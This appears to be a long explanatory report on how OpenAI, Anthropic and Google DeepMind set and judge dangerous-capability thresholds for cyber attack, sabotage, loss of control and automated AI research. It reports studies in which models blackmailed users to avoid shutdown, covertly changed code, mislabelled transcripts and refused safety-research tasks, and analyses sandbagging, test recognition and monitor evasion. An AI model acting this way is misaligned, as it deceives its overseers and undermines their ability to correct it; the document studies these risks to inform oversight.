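OpenAI was more restrictive with Astra. It released the model on September 3 but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend this access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk. Astra's published scores on the 20 recent flaws reflect Daybreak Blue access, so ordinary users should not expect the same performance.

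Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also mistakenly interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the action, but for developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops.

### Why ability doesn't determine the harm

OpenAI split the release because defenders need the same skills as attackers. A company has to find the flaws in its software before it can fix them. Even writing exploits helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of time.

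How much harm the ability causes therefore depends on who gets it first and how quickly they act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can find 50 serious flaws in a widely used program. If the program's makers get the model three months early and fix 45 of them, attackers who later get the same model have five left to use. If both sides get it on the same day and repairs take a month, attackers have up to 50 flaws to use in that month. The model would cross the same capability threshold in both cases.

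Early access for defenders helps less when users are slow to install updates. This is a particular concern for small, poorly protected networks like the ones AISI's range resembles, because their owners probably won't be among the first vetted testers. If their software suppliers are among those testers, the owners still benefit only once they install the updates. A wider release would let owners search their own networks for weaknesses, but it would also help attackers find them.

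OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its framework, which describes the danger at High as upsetting the balance between attack and defence. But the threshold refers only to what the model can do, and the tests are almost entirely about attack. Of the roughly fifteen sets of tests in Epoch AI's index, only one, from Microsoft, explicitly focuses on defence. To judge the balance, OpenAI would also need to know how fast organisations repair flaws and how soon attackers will get a similar model elsewhere.

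Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview although its policy had no cyber threshold, so a developer can make this judgement without one. A threshold still helps by forcing the developer to make the judgement before release. But OpenAI has a financial interest in the result. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. By declaring Astra Critical, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's release, but it also told cybersecurity customers that Astra was exceptionally good at the work OpenAI wanted to sell them.

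## Judging loss of control and automated AI research

To test a model's hacking ability, testers tell it to carry out an attack and check whether it succeeds. In a loss-of-control scenario, nobody tells the model to do harm, so a developer has to judge whether it could, whether it would get the chance, and whether it would try. A score on hard tasks is evidence of what a model could do, but it provides little evidence of what the model would try.

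"AI escapes human control" is also too vague to test. Since 2023, Anthropic has tried to replace it with narrower, testable claims and has discarded several versions.

### From self-copying to sabotage

Anthropic's first threshold concerned autonomous replication. Testers could roughly measure this ability with set tasks, including some that would take an expert two to eight hours. The threat model behind the tasks was underdeveloped, because replication alone doesn't harm anyone. Anthropic later explained that it had set the threshold partly to have one in place while it came to understand the threats better.

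In October 2024 Anthropic demoted replication to a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but reaching it would no longer make those safeguards compulsory. The same edition added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold into a lower level, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and an upper level for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

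The AI R&D-4 threshold was a proxy for the risk of sabotage. Anthropic explained in a May 2025 note that the danger at this level came mostly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, and generally didn't depend on anyone stealing the weights. A model that does a junior researcher's job needs access to code, experiments and training data, so it has chances to do damage that a chatbot lacks. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

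Anthropic started writing such cases before it had decided that any model required one. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the pilot report put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at very low but not negligible. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was still below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling the threshold out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

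Later that month, Anthropic rewrote its policy and gave sabotage and automated research separate thresholds. The sabotage threshold requires that heavy reliance on an AI system, wide access and some capacity for subterfuge together make it plausible that the system could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe through sabotage.

Reliance and access depend on the company as well as the model, so a model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable if its developer gave it wider permissions. The harm also differs from that in the weapons thresholds. Anthropic has to consider whether the model could, for example, corrupt its successor's safety tests, without needing to show how a model would kill thousands of people. Corrupting those tests is a much more specific event to look for.

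### The argument in steps

Anthropic gives the fullest version of its argument in its August 2026 Risk Report, which has a chapter on misalignment. A model is misaligned when its aims differ from those its developer intended. The chapter makes eight claims, which can be grouped by the part of the argument they support.

| Part of the argument | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Paths to harm | The threat modelling is sufficient |
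| Ability | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Propensity | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| | Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive is very unlikely |
| | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context is low |
| | The risk that somebody deliberately engineered misalignment is low |
| Opportunity | Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment |
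| | Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment |

Anthropic distinguishes reversible from irreversible threats in its internal use of models. It has a chance to repair reversible damage if monitoring finds it later, but when the damage would be irreversible, blocking the action beforehand is much more important. The company treats diffuse sandbagging as a separate threat, in which a model would do slightly worse work across many tasks, such as safety research, without any single act that a monitor could catch. It considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models less likely than from its own use.

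The claims about opportunity are weakest for pervasive misalignment. One plausible reason is that a model with the same hidden aim in every setting might still have that aim when checking the work of other copies of itself.

To support its claim that such misalignment is very unlikely, Anthropic relies on four lines of evidence:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
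- The particular training of these models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment, its investigation of how the models behave, suggests that it is unlikely.

No single line of evidence supports more than "unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Combining them works well only if they could fail separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two lines each make hidden misalignment five times less likely. If they are independent, together they make it 25 times less likely. But if both rely on the same tests, and those tests miss some kinds of misalignment, the second line may add almost nothing. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones probably overlap in this way, since it knows the earlier models partly through similar assessments.

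### Why the argument weakens as models improve

The simplest argument that a model poses little risk of sabotage is that it isn't good enough at it. Anthropic expects developers to rely heavily on this argument while the danger is only plausible. As models improve, developers also need monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive or sabotage.

Losing the simple argument makes a large difference. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, the chance of serious sabotage is the product of three probabilities: that a model has a harmful aim, that such a model could act on it covertly, and that the safeguards would then fail.

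| Situation | Harmful aim | Able to act covertly | Safeguards fail | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Its covert ability grows | 2% | 80% | 20% | About 1 in 310 |
| It also evades more of the monitoring | 2% | 80% | 50% | 1 in 125 |
| Testers also trust their evidence about its aims less | 5% | 80% | 50% | 1 in 50 |

The risk rises a hundredfold even though the model's aims may not have changed. In the last row, only the testers' confidence has fallen, because a model that can deceive its monitors can also deceive the people who test its aims. The three parts of the argument therefore tend to weaken together.

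Anthropic's risk ratings have risen as its models have improved. In April 2026, it rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for earlier models. While developing the model, Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It considered them tolerable for a model of this ability, but thought the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones. In an early copy of its risk report, Anthropic believed it had an achievable path to keeping the risks low. In a later copy, it claimed only an achievable path to significant improvement, at least for the failures it had already identified in Mythos Preview. By August, it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

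Outside review can correct some errors in these arguments. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report generally clear. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also ran a pilot assessment of the misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may find real mistakes, but it adds little assurance about Claude's own aims, since a model hiding harmful aims could write a reassuring review. Anthropic's policy accounts for this problem by requiring very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, along with a careful check on whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

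### Google's level for stealth

Google DeepMind used to treat misalignment as a separate, exploratory area, with levels based on instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out steps that serve a goal. In April 2026 it merged this area with its thresholds for AI research. It kept part of the old levels as a Tracked Capability Level, in the lower of its two tiers.

A model reaches this level if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness means discovering and using relevant details of the model's setting, and stealth means getting around basic oversight. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk and, if necessary, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk on the grounds that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities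 that would make it dangerous.

The merger makes some sense because an AI system that does research has more opportunities for sabotage. But Google requires a safety case only at a Critical Capability Level, and both of the levels in this area concern AI research. A model that was very good at evading oversight but mediocre at research would therefore get the lighter process, even though evading oversight makes sabotage hard to stop. Google also accepts risk at the stealth level partly based on evidence about the model's propensities, and that evidence is harder to trust when the model is good at stealth.

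### Testing what a model tends to do

To measure propensity, testers put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. The results so far are mixed. In 2025, researchers reported that models from several companies would, in some simulations, blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have since described four more failures in simulations of high-stakes work:

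- AI agents covertly changed code.
- They helped users commit fraud.
- They mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.
- They coached whistleblowers.

These case studies show that leading models can behave this way, but because the researchers chose the situations, they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

In 2026, AISI ran a test closer to the sabotage scenario, checking whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed case, but two of the Claude models often refused to help with safety-related research tasks. Refusals can also slow such research, although staff can see them happening. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer, by contrast, was not part of any simulation of misbehaviour that testers had planned.

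Test results are also harder to interpret if a model can recognise tests. In the same study, AISI found that Claude models could tell tests from real use when asked to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would misbehave in one of every 100 real situations that gave it the opportunity. If it can't recognise tests, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a failure. If it instead recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only one test in 2,000 on average and has about a 61% chance of a perfect record. So 1,000 clean results, which would be strong reassurance if the model couldn't recognise tests, are almost worthless if it recognises most of them.

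A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have anyway, so recognition doesn't prove bad intentions. It can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model treats an implausible scenario as fiction and plays along. Testers can reduce the problem by making scenarios more realistic and checking records of real use. Anthropic also plans to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for evidence beyond the model's behaviour, and to test its auditing methods with adversarial exercises. One limitation Anthropic lists for its August argument is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

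### Thresholds for automated AI research

Automated research is a danger even if every model behaves well. When models improve very quickly, a company has less time to test each one, and people may stop understanding how it builds them. Anthropic also fears that faster AI research could bring forward all the other threats it considers. Its threshold nominally covers research in any field where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, the company tests models only on AI research, where it expects them to be strongest and progress to be easier to assess.

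The three companies describe the danger differently.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation |
| Google DeepMind | People have used the model to accelerate AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |
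| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Critical: a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps each researcher, so a model could reach it without greatly changing the pace of progress. The part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that measures pace requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires twice the earlier pace, and Google DeepMind gives no figure. Google DeepMind's lower threshold applies only once the acceleration has happened, whereas Anthropic's can apply when the company expects it to happen.

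OpenAI associates Critical with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to an OpenAI post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the present pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

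In one respect, a model's ability to do AI research is easier to measure than its potential for misuse. A bioterrorist might get more out of a model than the developer's testers did, but Google doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than it does at using its models for AI research. It can therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence, in addition to tests.

### What doubling means

In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, AI developers normally use three times as much computing power each year as the year before, and better methods get three times as much out of each unit of it. Together, these have the same effect as using 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power, which Anthropic calls a ninefold effective scale-up. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, which requires a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scale-up. Twice the normal scale-up, or 18-fold, would be only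 about 1.3 times the normal pace.

Automation mostly affects the methods, because faster research alone doesn't give a developer new data centres. If computing power still grows threefold in a year, methods have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. Methods normally take three years to improve that much.

The next table also shows what happens if researchers become twice as productive, assuming for illustration that progress in methods grows with the square root of research effort. Returns might diminish like this because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, or because they try the easiest ideas first.

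| Change | Growth in computing power | Improvement in methods | Effective scale-up | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 1 |
| Researchers are twice as productive | 3 times | 4.7 times | 14 times | 1.2 |
| Methods improve twice as fast | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 1.5 |
| Methods improve three times as fast | 3 times | 27 times | 81 times | 2 |

Under these assumptions, researchers would have to become nine times as productive for the overall pace to double. The exact figure depends on the square root, but even without that assumption, a company can make its staff much more productive and remain well short of the threshold.

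Anthropic's February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of AI progress from 2018–2024 into one, which readers could take to mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities.

In its July revision, Anthropic decided not to count cases where AI's help only offsets a slowdown, because the earlier trend might simply continue. Suppose that AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without help from AI, perhaps because developers could no longer expand their computing power so quickly, but continues at the old pace with that help. AI has then doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the pace has not increased. The pace must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without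 them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

This revision suits a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but is less suited to catching a loss of human oversight of the research. In the example, AI systems supply half the progress, and staff may understand much less of the work than before, even though the measured pace hasn't changed. Anthropic would have to catch that case through its sabotage threshold, or wait until models could replace the whole research staff.

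### How far research has accelerated

Developers first used task-based tests to look for automated research, but these tests have reached their limits. In early 2025, METR estimated that the best models could complete software tasks that take people about an hour with 50% reliability. Leading models have since reached time horizons above 16 hours, a range where METR considers its estimates unreliable with its current tasks. Webull reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests of research ability had also begun to saturate by August 2026, which made the company less confident that its models were below the threshold.

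Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August, and Mowshowitz lists it among critics' concerns in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This share doesn't translate directly into speed. If the tasks Claude leads once took 26% of staff time and everything else still took as long as before, the work as a whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast, even if Claude did those tasks instantly. Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, so the real effect could be larger.

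Employees' own impressions are even less reliable. In informal polls in October, some thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

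The best available evidence is how quickly successive models improve. Anthropic tracks this pace with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compares the recent estimates.

| Source | Estimated pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
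| METR's assessment, November 2026 | About 1.9 times |

METR's figure is higher partly because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The figure's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether the pace has doubled. When METR also allowed for other uncertainties, it estimated a pace about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

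METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI. If both that figure and the 1.9 estimate are right, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2 times the old one. Actual progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast as progress without AI, which is below Anthropic's threshold. But this calculation assumes that AI had barely affected the old pace. If AI was already helping a lot by 2025, the true ratio is higher.

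The index could err in either direction. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. METR also suspects that progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But the figure could understate future progress if researchers hand over more of their work to the models. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion.

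People with access to similar evidence have read it differently. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, in its review of the August report, calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic had put the factor below two. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the later assessment and Anthropic's policy, thought it looked as if the company had now crossed it.

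Outsiders can't easily decide between them. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is reasonable, but it means that developers will keep more of the evidence about dangerous acceleration secret as that acceleration becomes more valuable.

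A measure shared by all developers would make comparison easier. OpenAI has proposed combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those improvements account for much of a model's usefulness for research.

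On November 2, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it might imminently meet the threshold. It also admitted that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 9, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, citing expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

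The two November judgements are compatible, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Benchmark scores reflect research finished months earlier, so a developer that waits for them may act too late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. As Zinner points out, Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

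## Deciding whether a threshold has been reached

Tests rarely give a developer a plain yes or no. Some scores are high and others low, experts disagree, and some of the most important questions have no test at all. The developer still has to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that the developer cannot rule it out. Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex treated "cannot rule out" as a yes and added safeguards. Under that practice, a no is the hard answer to justify, because the developer has to show that its testers brought out what the model can do and that the model is far enough below the threshold to stay below it until the next test.

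### Getting the most out of a model

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that the testers failed to bring it out. OpenAI therefore tries to get as much out of the model as the attacker in its threat scenario could. It tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. If it planned to release a model's weights, it might also train the model further before testing, since attackers could do the same.

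The choice of testing technique can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose a hypothetical model solves each task in a set one time in five, so it scores 20% on single attempts. Testers can also use best-of-N, in which the model tries each task N times and they keep the best answer. With ten independent tries, the model's chance of solving a task is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Anthropic's 2023 policy used passing half the tasks as a trigger for autonomous abilities, so this model would reach that trigger with ten tries but not with one. The higher score is the relevant one for an attacker who can tell which of ten answers works.

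OpenAI treats even a thorough test's result as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model. A model can therefore cross a threshold months after its release without any change to its weights.

To study propensity, testers need the model to behave as it would in real use. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features associated with recognising fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its apparent improvement. Such experiments give testers some idea how much to discount a good result.

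### Leaving a margin for progress

A developer that tests every six months also needs a margin for the progress it expects between tests. Anthropic's first policy set this margin at a factor of six in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods. The next table applies that margin to Anthropic's example of normal progress, in which effective compute grows ninefold a year.

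| Pace of progress | Growth in six months | Time to use up a sixfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 times | 9.8 months |
| 1.5 times normal | 5.2 times | 6.5 months |
| Twice normal | 9 times | 4.9 months |

If models improve at the normal pace, the successors of a model at the edge of the margin will still be below the threshold at the next test. At twice that pace, they will cross it about a month before the test. Recent estimates put Anthropic's pace at 1.5 to 1.9 times the earlier trend, so a sixfold margin would now last five to six and a half months.

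Testing more often when progress speeds up would help. The 2024 edition of Anthropic's policy required full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after training. But a margin in compute is only useful if the developer knows how much a given increase improves a model's abilities, and Anthropic found that it couldn't predict this with confidence.

That was one of four lapses Anthropic admitted in October 2024, when it reviewed the first year of its policy:

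- It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although on one reading the policy required an update.
- Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N.
- In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

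Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay, which the teams used to improve their elicitation. The missing margin is more serious, because without it a good result is weak evidence about the months that follow. Anthropic argued that abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Yet its chief executive had told governments a year earlier that specific skills arrive unpredictably, and in its August 2026 Risk Report Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument.

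Anthropic responded to three of the four lapses by changing the policy. For example, it extended the testing interval from three months to six, reasoning that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It addressed the fourth lapse, weak elicitation, by changing its practice and starting to track the gaps systematically.

### When a precaution pays for itself

How likely does it have to be that a model has crossed a threshold before safeguards are worth their cost? The numbers in this illustration are invented. Safeguards cost 10. If the model has crossed the threshold, releasing it without them causes an average loss of 100, and they would prevent 80% of that loss. If it hasn't crossed, they prevent nothing. Where *p* is the chance that the model has crossed, the expected benefit is

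*p* × 0.8 × 100 = 80*p*.

This exceeds the cost of 10 when *p* is above 10/80, or 12.5%. A team that is 80% confident that its model is below the threshold should therefore still add the safeguards, because its *p* is 20%.

| Change to the example | Safeguards pay once the chance exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| The loss is 1,000 | 1.25% |
| The safeguards prevent only 40% of the loss | 25% |
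| The safeguards cost 40 | 50% |
| The company counts only a tenth of the loss | Never |

More testing can also be worthwhile. At a 20% chance, adding the safeguards immediately has an expected net benefit of 16 − 10 = 6. With a perfect test, the developer would add them only if they were needed, and the expected net benefit would be 0.2 × (80 − 10) = 14. The test is therefore worth up to 8, provided that the developer holds the model back during testing.

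Developers making real decisions have none of these numbers. "Cannot rule out" could mean a chance of 2% or of 40%, which are on opposite sides of the line in the example. The loss of 100 is an average over every possible outcome, from no attack to a catastrophe, and nobody has the data to calculate it for biology. Attackers adapt, so a safeguard that stops 80% of the harm today may stop much less next year. Costs are somewhat easier to estimate. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, but that figure excludes lost sales and the legitimate research that safeguards block.

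The last row of the table describes a problem that better numbers wouldn't solve. A company pays for its safeguards in full, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. A company that considered only its own finances might therefore correctly conclude that the safeguards weren't worth buying.

### From fixed tests to an affirmative case

Without these figures, a developer needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is unclear. Under Anthropic's earlier fixed tests, a model passed if the tests failed to detect an ability. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this approach with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is below each threshold, so gaps in the evidence now count against that conclusion.

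The new rule also left more to judgement. When Anthropic announced it, one critic replied that the outcome now depended on Dario Amodei and on Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who had just become Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries out the policy. Another reader pointed out that the two men could only approve or reject a report arguing that a model was below the threshold. This gave them a veto, but they couldn't clear a model if the team's report hadn't made the case. The old policy hadn't fully specified its tests in advance either. The critic withdrew both criticisms but still considered the new rule less objective, because an opaque internal process had replaced triggers such as passing half the tasks.

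The critic was right about this, because an outsider with the results can check whether a score exceeds 50% but can't check in the same way whether an internal report should have persuaded anyone. Still, the new rule did constrain Anthropic, which activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold.

### From lists of controls to arguments

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar change to its safeguards. It replaced fixed lists of controls for future models with arguments that the risk is low. It still describes the protections such an argument would probably need, but a developer could meet the standard in another way.

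Developers can therefore conclude less than they used to from a model crossing a threshold. Even when they are confident that the model has the capability, they still have to estimate how much risk remains with their actual safeguards in place.

A full argument of this kind is a safety case. It has a main claim, smaller claims that together support it, evidence for each of them, and a statement of what the argument assumes or leaves out. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, distinguish three kinds of argument that developers use:

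- **Inability:** the model lacks the dangerous capability.
- **Control:** safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the capability.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

For a model that has crossed the threshold, only control and alignment arguments remain.

### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes its arguments in Risk Reports, which it has promised to issue every three to six months. Each report covers all of its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models covered in earlier reports. The next table compares the policy's requirements with the August 2026 chapter on misalignment, which is more than 60 pages long.

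| Part | What Anthropic has to provide | In the August 2026 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | How the harm could happen, and why the company chose to assess it | A threat model with specific pathways |
| Evidence | Tests of what the models can do and how they behave | Claims about covert abilities and about known and unknown misalignment |
| Safeguards | The protections in place and how well they work | A description of monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes |
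| Remaining risk | The absolute risk left after safeguards | Assessments of each pathway and of the whole |
| Plans | How the company will keep monitoring and reducing the risk | A section on future work |

A reader can object to one step in Anthropic's reasoning without accepting or rejecting the whole report. For example, Anthropic claims that safeguards will probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that is already known or that appears only in certain contexts. It divides this into four smaller claims, one of which concerns reversible damage from models used inside the company. An appendix describes the automated monitoring that reviews records of the models' activity, along with tests of that monitoring. Evidence that the monitoring missed many harmful actions would weaken both the claim about reversible damage and the overall rating.

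The ratings themselves are harder to dispute because Anthropic states its main claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". In the example with the 12.5% line, someone who takes "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance would make the opposite decision from someone who takes it to mean 30%.

The policy also requires Anthropic to state whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to report cases where its safeguards departed from its earlier descriptions. The August report included a large departure. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months in the company's exchanges with contractors, and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. Even a careful argument about remaining risk fails if a safeguard isn't running, and more thorough testing of the model would not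 have revealed the problem.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests on each model covered by its framework. A score that reaches a preset level suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a round of expert red-teaming. If all the automated scores are below the preset levels, the group may conclude without further work that the model is below the High threshold. Poor elicitation is especially dangerous at this stage because it can produce low scores that end the inquiry before a deep dive.

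If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the ways harm could occur, the protections against each, and the risk that remains. The panel then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient.

However, the panel only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. The company's leadership appoints the panel's members and chair, and can decide without the panel's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

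In 2026, OpenAI reorganised the teams below the panel. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says its leads for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in separate teams are responsible for separate dangers. This may bring more expertise to each danger, but somebody still has to notice risks that combine them, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to escape oversight.

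At Anthropic, subject experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. This power is broader than the veto of 2024. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the company's directors. A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk.

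Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its February 2025 framework assigned approval of its response plans to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who make the decision would also have to explain a delay to investors and customers. Anthropic partly compensates for this by involving its staff. It shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous reports of violations, and sends any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. It also promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether its judgements were right.

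### Reviewers from outside

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there, and the trust must approve them. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment within 30 days.

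By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report, so the review is more likely to influence the next decision than the current one. METR published its assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20, about two months after the report itself. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

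Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not whether it left anything out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But readers of such reviews can't know whether Anthropic has blocked others.

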